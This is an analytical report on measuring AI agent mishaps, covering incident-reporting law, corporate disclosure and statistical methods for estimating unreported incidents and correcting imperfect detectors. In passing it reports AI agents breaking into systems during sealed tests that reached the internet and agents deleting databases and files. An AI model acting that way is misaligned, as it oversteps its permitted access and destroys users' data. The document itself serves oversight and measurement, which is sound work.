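The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are harder to classify because they happened during tests. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A company could argue that a sealed test that accidentally reached the internet was never meant to take place in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face involved both an internal OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also used, so whether the exemption applies might depend on which model did what.

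Timing limits the duty even where it clearly applies. The five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that never searched its logs would never face a deadline. Anthropic held logs of an April break-in for about three months before it searched them, so its five days would have begun in late July.

The EU does require some searching for incidents. Code signatories must follow news reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed not to know about a post as widely read as Crane's. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced models must also monitor how their products perform after release. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data. A company could therefore search every log or mostly read the news, and comply either way.

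### Why companies stay silent

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to build and share their own collections of incidents. Eight years after he began, few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames this largely on liability. Someone who sues a company for damages must establish a harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm. Courts can order the company to hand over its reports, so a frank account of what went wrong would help the person suing.

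McGregor thinks this risk is growing because American courts are beginning to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction. Roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

The argument helps explain why companies avoid the word "incident", but they may still have the information for a count under other names. McGregor notes that many collect "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and flaws in their models. Some companies also disclose serious cases despite the risk of lawsuits, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in July 2026, though neither disclosure included a count of mishaps among customers.

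McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it could also make mishaps harder to count, because outsiders would see a list of improvements instead of the events behind them.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission does not regard filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies in their dealings with the regulator, but a customer who has lost data would care more about the facts in the report than about whether filing it was an admission.

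### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US already have to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, tests how well this duty covers AI incidents. It matches 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the event.

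Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. The researchers could then check whether a company had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing:

| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after ("covered") | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards ("eventually disclosed") | 99 | 5.2% |
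| Only before ("dropped") | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

The 50% is the share of cases counted as missed because the company never mentioned that type of risk. A case counts as covered if the company gave a general warning, even if it never mentioned the incident, so the figure doesn't measure how many incidents companies hid. It also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The missed share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any warning about harm from AI counts as coverage.

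Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which is the more telling figure for a count of mishaps. Even this isn't a reporting probability in the usual sense, since the incidents were already public and most were probably too small to matter to investors. Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of 150 cases, possibly because a single failure rarely makes a difference to a company of its size.

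Companies missed 98% of incidents that damaged society more broadly, for example through disinformation, but only 33% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. For system failures since 2024, the figure was 19%. A deleted database would probably count as a system failure, so an agent mishap is more likely than most AI incidents to match a warning in a filing. But the warning may be of little use for counting mishaps. Meta, for example, told investors about possible errors by AI agents without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

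The sample includes only companies that file with the US securities regulator, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Its incidents come from databases that rely on news reports. Language models did most of the labelling, though their labels closely matched those of human coders on samples. The researchers couldn't see what each incident cost the company, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost too little to mention or the company should have disclosed it.

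### Mandatory, confidential or both?

A mandatory system can penalize people for failing to report, but they report little beyond what the law defines.

Aviation has a confidential alternative. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details from their reports. McGregor credits aviation's blameless culture with making people willing to report, because they expect the system to prevent the same mistake from happening again instead of punishing them.

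A confidential reporting service might suit agent mishaps well, because people who lose data have often made a mistake too, such as leaving a powerful access token in a file or working without a backup. The developer who lost 48,218 files posted about it on Reddit and was scolded. A confidential service could have collected the same facts without exposing the developer to public criticism.

But confidential reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them, and the number sent depends on how many people have heard of the system and trust it. Reports of overwritten files could double after a popular programming podcast mentioned the service, even if the mishap rate hadn't changed. NASA's reports have the same limitation, though they are useful for learning how things go wrong.

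*Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, summarises a March 2024 report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase. They recommend combining mandatory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for everything else, and an easy way for the public to report. They also propose a standard classification and an independent agency to investigate major cases. Their evidence comes partly from healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

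For agents, the three channels would catch different mishaps. A provider could report a break-in it found in its logs, an engineer could confidentially describe an outage her employer had kept quiet, and a freelancer could report lost files. The channels would also overlap, so each report would need enough detail, such as the time and the product, for someone to recognise two accounts of the same event. This is harder with confidential reports, because those details may also identify the person reporting.

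In CSET's 2024 comparison of government initiatives, only China's provided for reports from the public. The EU's code has since made some provision for them by requiring signatories to tell users and others about any direct reporting channels that exist.

### More reports from the same agents

A legal duty to report would almost certainly raise the count, even if agents behaved as before. Suppose agents cause 1,000 serious data losses a year and companies voluntarily report 2% of them. If a law raises that share to 40%, the count goes from 20 to 400. If the number of losses also halves that year, the count still rises to 200, and journalists will report a tenfold increase in serious losses.

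Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011 on disclosing cyber risks. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that, before the guidance, companies tended to warn of these risks when they were more likely to suffer a breach. Afterward, companies disclosed the risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the link between warnings and later breaches weakened. A reader who took each new warning as a sign of danger would have mistaken what was mainly a change in disclosure practice for a growing threat. The parallel with a mishap count is only partial, because these were warnings and not reports of actual breaches.

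Regulators can prepare for such a jump by continuing the old count alongside the new one for a year or two, and by comparing later years only with others under the same rule. They should also record when each mishap happened. Otherwise, if a company searches its old logs in the first month of a new law, the mishaps it finds will appear to have happened that month.

### Cost, trivial reports and candour

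Reporting takes time, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. A provider with good monitoring could produce a monthly total with fairly little work, but a five-person startup that deploys an agent may have nobody to write a causal analysis. This is a good reason to put the main duty on providers, which hold many of the logs, and to ask small deployers for a short form at most.

The Commission's draft guidance restricts the duty to report to serious incidents, to avoid sending authorities a stream of reports that need no action. This makes sense if officials must investigate every case, but the count will miss small losses.

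Receiving reports takes much less staff time than investigating them. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 20 million weekly users of OpenAI's coding and work agents lost files in a year, a duty to report every loss would produce 20,000 reports. About a dozen officials could read them all in a year, at an hour each, but investigating each one for a week would take more than 400 officials. A regulator could therefore require full reports on serious cases and only totals for the rest, along with the number of agent runs.

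The objection that a duty to report would penalise candour is harder to answer. A company that searches thoroughly for mishaps may get worse headlines and more lawsuits than a careless competitor. Publishing only an industry total would protect the thorough company, but customers could no longer tell which products were safer. Publishing each company's figures with a description of how it searched would be fairer, if readers looked at both.

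Lawmakers could also bar courts from using the report as evidence, while still letting people who have lost data use the underlying logs. Companies would then risk less by reporting honestly, and victims would keep their best evidence. The protection would be incomplete, since lawyers could still learn from a report which logs to ask for.

McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where reporting is well established and politically easier. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define kinds of AI incident and set up a path towards federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first. Starting with security would capture break-ins by agents but initially leave out accidental deletions. The resulting count could look much like the Agent Incident Registry's, where security disclosures and research demonstrations outnumber accidents three to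 one.

A reporting duty may also achieve less if the reports are kept secret. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The mines' regulator presumably knew about many of those injuries already, so publishing the records seems to have put some extra pressure on operators. Reports that stay with the AI Office could help officials act on individual cases, but customers choosing between two agents would know no more than they do now.

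## Can an incomplete count be corrected?

Researchers could use an incomplete count of agent mishaps to estimate the total, or at least to tell whether mishaps are becoming more common. Ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all, and epidemiologists use them to estimate how many people have an infection without testing everyone. Each method depends on an assumption that researchers can't confirm from the count alone.

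### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. An ecologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and later nets a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With lists of n₁ and n₂ cases, of which m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

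Suppose users describe 60 mishaps in public posts and 200 in support tickets in one year, and 12 mishaps appear in both. Then 6% of the mishaps in the tickets also became public. If the same share of all mishaps became public, the 60 public ones imply a total of 1,000. The two lists contain 248 different mishaps, so about 752 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is small, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 600 to 1,600 from chance alone.

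*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for using this formula. The population must not change during the count, and researchers must match cases correctly across the lists. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other.

A past year's mishaps are a fixed population, so the first condition is easy to meet. Matching cases is harder, because someone may post under a pseudonym and contact support under their real name. If staff recognised only 6 of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would double to 2,000.

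Posts and tickets are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose publicity makes people who post about a mishap more likely to file a ticket too, and the overlap is 30 instead of 12. With lists of the same length, the estimate falls to 400, although agents still caused 1,000 mishaps. If people who get a quick refund decide not to post, the overlap could instead be 4, and the estimate would be 3,000. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same two errors in disease records, where a positive link between lists makes the estimated total too low and a negative link makes it too high.

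Sometimes a case passes directly from one list to the other. For example, a provider's staff might see a complaint on X and open a ticket themselves. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and compare them to fish that a researcher takes from the first net and adds to the second. Those fish don't help estimate how many are in the lake. If staff had created the 18 extra overlaps in this way, there would be 218 tickets and the estimate would be 436, still less than half the true total.

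Adding more lists doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Jones and colleagues used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. The lists contained 192,551 people. With three lists, researchers can allow for some links between them, but not for every possible link at once. Four models with different assumptions fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Under the usual rules, the researchers would have chosen the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. When the researchers added prison records as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave 1.6 million.

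Lists can also be linked because some mishaps are more noticeable than others. Suppose that agents wipe 100 databases and lose 1,600 single files. Each wiped database has a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and each lost file has a 5% chance. Each list then contains 130 mishaps, and they share 29. The formula gives about 583 mishaps instead of 1,700, even though no post affected whether anyone filed a ticket. It gives the correct totals of 100 and 1,600 when applied to each kind of mishap separately. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) makes the same point about lists that cover different regions. But researchers can separate cases only by features they have recorded, and they may not know which features matter.

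Mishaps that nobody notices cannot appear on either list. If agents had also silently overwritten 5,000 files, the estimate in the first example would still be 1,000.

The Agent Incident Registry's 602 candidates included 115 duplicates, the kind of data this method uses. Kumar and colleagues warn that these duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources they searched overlap and aren't random samples. News sites, for example, often report on security advisories, so finding an event in both places is weak evidence of how many events appeared in neither.

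The formula's result could be very misleading. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found six incidents in common between lists of 20 and 16 from two incident databases, which gives an estimated total of about 53. At best, that estimates how many incidents could have made the news and had "agent" in the title. It is clearly too low to be the total for all agent mishaps, even allowing for different definitions, because *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* confirmed more than ten times as many coding-agent failures on GitHub alone.

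### Bounds

A researcher who doesn't know the exact reporting probability can still put bounds on the total number of incidents by choosing a range of probabilities that seems credible and calculating the lowest and highest totals consistent with it. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for missing data, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using it with AI incident databases. They note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they don't work out an example.

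Early COVID-19 figures show how the method works. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, found that only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by 6 April 2020. Without any assumption about the other 99.5%, anywhere from none to all of them could have had the virus, so the test results revealed almost nothing about the statewide infection rate.

Manski and Molinari then assumed only that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people. This was reasonable because testing was mostly limited to people with symptoms or a known contact. The assumption narrowed the possible infection rate to between 0.1% and 51.7%. The upper limit stayed high partly because the tests missed infections. The researchers allowed for the possibility that up to 40% of people who tested negative had been infected.

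A provider could use the same reasoning with its logs. Suppose staff examine 1% of runs, mostly after complaints, and find a mishap in 2% of those. Without further assumptions, the mishap rate for all runs is between 0.02% and 99.02%. If the other runs go wrong no more often than the examined ones, the upper limit falls to 2%. That assumption is plausible when complaints determine which runs staff read, but less so when staff search for something unrelated to the mishap, such as the signs of internet access that Anthropic looked for.

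For a count of reported mishaps, researchers can apply the adjustment for unreported road crashes twice. If C is the count and the unreported share lies between u₁ and u₂, the true number lies between

C / (1 − u₁) and C / (1 − u₂)

The next table applies this to 100 reported mishaps in 10 million runs, assuming that all the reports are correct:

| Assumed unreported share | True number of mishaps | Mishaps per million runs |
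|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 125 to 167 | 12.5 to 16.7 |
| 50% to 80% | 200 to 500 | 20 to 50 |
| 80% to 98% | 500 to 5,000 | 50 to 500 |
| 90% to 99.9% | 1,000 to 100,000 | 100 to 10,000 |

The ranges in the first and third rows are both about 20 percentage points wide, but in one the highest total is only a third above the lowest, and in the other it is ten times the lowest. Road safety researchers can narrow their range with household surveys, but nobody has a comparable survey for agents.

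Bounds work better when researchers know how many cases are uncertain. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Of all the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved realized harm. They reassigned the debatable records to make that share as low as possible, then as high as possible, and got 27% and 42%. This range is useful because the team could list every debatable record, which nobody can do for unreported mishaps.

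Better assumptions can also narrow a range. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) put limits on how often tests miss infections and how selectively people are tested. Fairly early in the pandemic, the resulting bounds ruled out the suggestion that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu. For agents, the most useful limit would be on how often people notice a lost file. Researchers could study this by asking volunteers to use an agent that sometimes misplaces files.

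### Trends

People often want to know whether agents are becoming safer more than they want to know the number of mishaps. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for finding this out with incomplete data. The analyst starts with a question in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For agents, it might be "Among coding agent runs with permission to delete files, how many delete a file that the user wanted to keep, per year?" The wording determines in advance whether chatbots, blocked commands and files restored from a backup belong in the count.

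The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by an estimate from several partial sources, then experts' judgement. If the experts can't agree, or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

If exposure is growing, the result is "escalating" when harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence doesn't establish either trend. The analyst also states how far off each estimate could be, and a simulation then calculates how much weight each label deserves.

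Mengesha and colleagues put 91% of the weight on "mitigating" for robotaxi crashes. For chatbots' responses to users at risk of self-harm, they put 59% on "mitigating", 32% on "unclassifiable" and 10% on "escalating". They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

The self-harm result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own models. The researchers took the share of conversations that chatbots handled badly from those figures, then multiplied it by the number of conversations to calculate the number of harmful responses. The apparent improvement is therefore the one OpenAI reported, applied to every chatbot. An error in the number of conversations would matter less, since it would affect the estimates of both harm and exposure.

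The method can also end without an answer, as it did for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues classified neither harm nor exposure because nobody knew how many attacks the companies had faced.

For agents, "unclassifiable" would often be the right answer today. Suppose reported mishaps tripled while use grew sixfold, so that reported mishaps per run halved. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the same calculation would still put about 55% of the weight on "unclassifiable".

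### When does a stable bias cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst measures both periods the same way. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs in one year and 20 million in the next, and one run in 10,000 ends in a mishap in both years. If users report 2% of mishaps each year, the count rises from 20 to 40, which is two per million runs in both years. An analyst who doesn't know the 2% figure can still correctly conclude that the mishap rate hasn't changed.

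If viral stories raise the reporting probability to 3% in the second year, the count becomes 60. Reported mishaps per run rise by half even though agents are no worse. Using the same search terms and definitions each year doesn't prevent this, because the analyst can't hold the interest of journalists and users constant.

Public interest in AI failures does change. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025. Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny.

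Trends can mislead even if reporting habits stay the same. Suppose users always report half of all wiped databases and 1% of lost files. In the first year, agents cause 100 of each, and the count is 51. In the second year, they wipe 50 databases and lose 1,000 files, and the count is 35. Reported mishaps fall by almost a third while the true number rises from 200 to 1,050. Counting wiped databases and lost files separately would prevent this error, and an analyst who starts with a precise question is more likely to do so.

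Comparing only two periods can also hide changes between them, such as the fall and recovery in the Loss of Control Observatory's count between March and August 2026.

### Random samples of logs

A random sample of logs can include mishaps that nobody noticed, as long as the logs contain evidence of them. Providers have too many runs for people to read, so they usually have an AI model flag the suspicious ones. But the model will miss some mishaps and flag some harmless runs.

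Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978. It uses three quantities:

- The flagged rate is the share of all runs that the detector flags.
- Sensitivity is the share of runs with a mishap that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of runs without a mishap that it correctly leaves unflagged.

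The flagged runs consist of real mishaps and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.6%. The true rate is 0.001 / 0.796, or about 0.13%. In a million runs, the detector would flag 5,000, of which about 1,000 would be mishaps and 4,000 false alarms. It would also miss about 250 mishaps.

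If the specificity were 99.4%, the corrected rate would be −0.13%, which is impossible. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless runs should produce about 6,000 false alarms in a million runs even if no agent made a mistake, but this one flagged only 5,000 runs in total. A negative result therefore means the assumed specificity is wrong for these runs or chance has distorted one of the figures. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the formula often produces negative rates and that people wrongly treat a test's accuracy as exactly known.

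In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction reduced this rate to 2.4%, but it used a specificity estimate from another study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate.

This problem is worse when mishaps are rare. To measure a specificity of 99.6% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 15,000 harmless runs. Even then, the true rate in the earlier example could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate confidence intervals that include this uncertainty, and how to divide the human checks between the two kinds of case. In one of its examples,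 about 200 checked cases are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be fine for grading exam answers, but it is far too wide for measuring a mishap rate well below 1%.

### Detectors that miss a kind of mishap

No correction can help if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 defects in them, such as mistakes with customers' carts or order confirmations. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula can't produce a positive estimate.

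The AI model behind the check often detected such problems, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it usually recorded them under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail result also did not depend on the scores. A provider could likewise have a model that detects deletions but a reporting system that counts only security breaches.

A detector's accuracy can also change when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of accuracy figures for several models is valid only if the detector is equally accurate on all of them. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's planned deletions were easier to catch than GPT-5.5's, correcting Sol's count with the detector's sensitivity on GPT-5.5 would overestimate how many deletions were missed and make Sol look worse than it was.

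Complaints are a convenient source of known mishaps for measuring a detector's sensitivity, but they can overstate it. A detector may catch nine in ten of the deletions that users complained about but hardly any silent overwrites.

### Why people must check both flagged and unflagged runs

Checking flagged runs reveals false alarms, which can be very common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to find problems in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. A second pass by a model rejected almost half of the 29,896 episodes from the first. In some rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't complained about. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent without access to files or tool calls that were missing from the log. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes.

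Staff can find what the detector missed only by checking unflagged runs. Suppose they read 500 of the 5,000 flagged runs from the earlier example and find 100 mishaps, which implies about 1,000 among all the flagged runs. They also read a random 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged runs and find three, which implies about 300 more. The total is about 1,300, or 0.13% of runs. Because this estimate partly depends on only three finds, a fair range would be roughly 1,000 to 2,000. This method requires fewer readings than measuring the detector's specificity and gives a narrower range. At ten minutes per run, the reading would take one person about a year.

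*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used this design on a small scale to check three automated judges of agents' behaviour. For each judge, a person read four runs it had flagged, three it hadn't and three borderline ones, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers weighted the results by how common each group was. Thirty readings can reveal an obvious fault in a judge, but not a failure that affects one run in 1,000.

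Finding nothing in a small sample is weak evidence too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates how many transcripts reviewers must read without finding a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below a given level. If reviewers miss half of all violations, they must read about 120 transcripts to rule out a rate above 5%. By the same calculation, they would need to read about 6,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

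Human readers also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. Having two people read each run would give a better count but roughly double the work. Providers could save some of that work by sampling only runs with a large deletion, where mishaps are more common, but they would then learn nothing about small mishaps.

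### Who could use these methods today?

The table ranks the methods from the least demanding to the most:

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it today | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A count and a credible range for the unreported share | Anyone | A range for the total, often very wide |
| Trends | Two comparable counts, two measures of use and stable reporting | Outside researchers, for products with published usage figures | Whether the mishap rate rose or fell |
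| Capture-recapture | Two lists with matching details and no link between them | Providers, or researchers with access to their tickets | The number of mishaps that people noticed |
| Random samples of logs | Complete logs, permission to read them and many hours of human checking | Providers and the evaluators they admit | The mishap rate, including some mishaps that nobody noticed |

A log audit is the most informative method, but it also takes the most work. Mengesha and colleagues told prospective users that evaluating one trend question takes an hour or two, whereas a log audit could take a year of somebody's time. A provider that can do only a small audit could still use it to improve its other counts.

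In the sampled audit described earlier, auditors read 1,000 of 100,000 runs with a large deletion and found 20 mistaken ones. Suppose they also check the company's 200 support tickets about such deletions and find that users had reported 2 of the 20. This is capture-recapture with a random sample as one of the lists. Publicity can't influence which runs a random draw selects, so the two lists are independent. The formula gives 200 × 20 / 2 = 2,000 mistaken deletions, the same as scaling up the sample.

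The audit also suggests that users report about one mistaken deletion in ten. The company could multiply later ticket counts by ten to estimate a rough total, but because the reporting rate is based on only two matches, the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The company would need to repeat the audit from time to time, especially after a viral story or a change to the support form.
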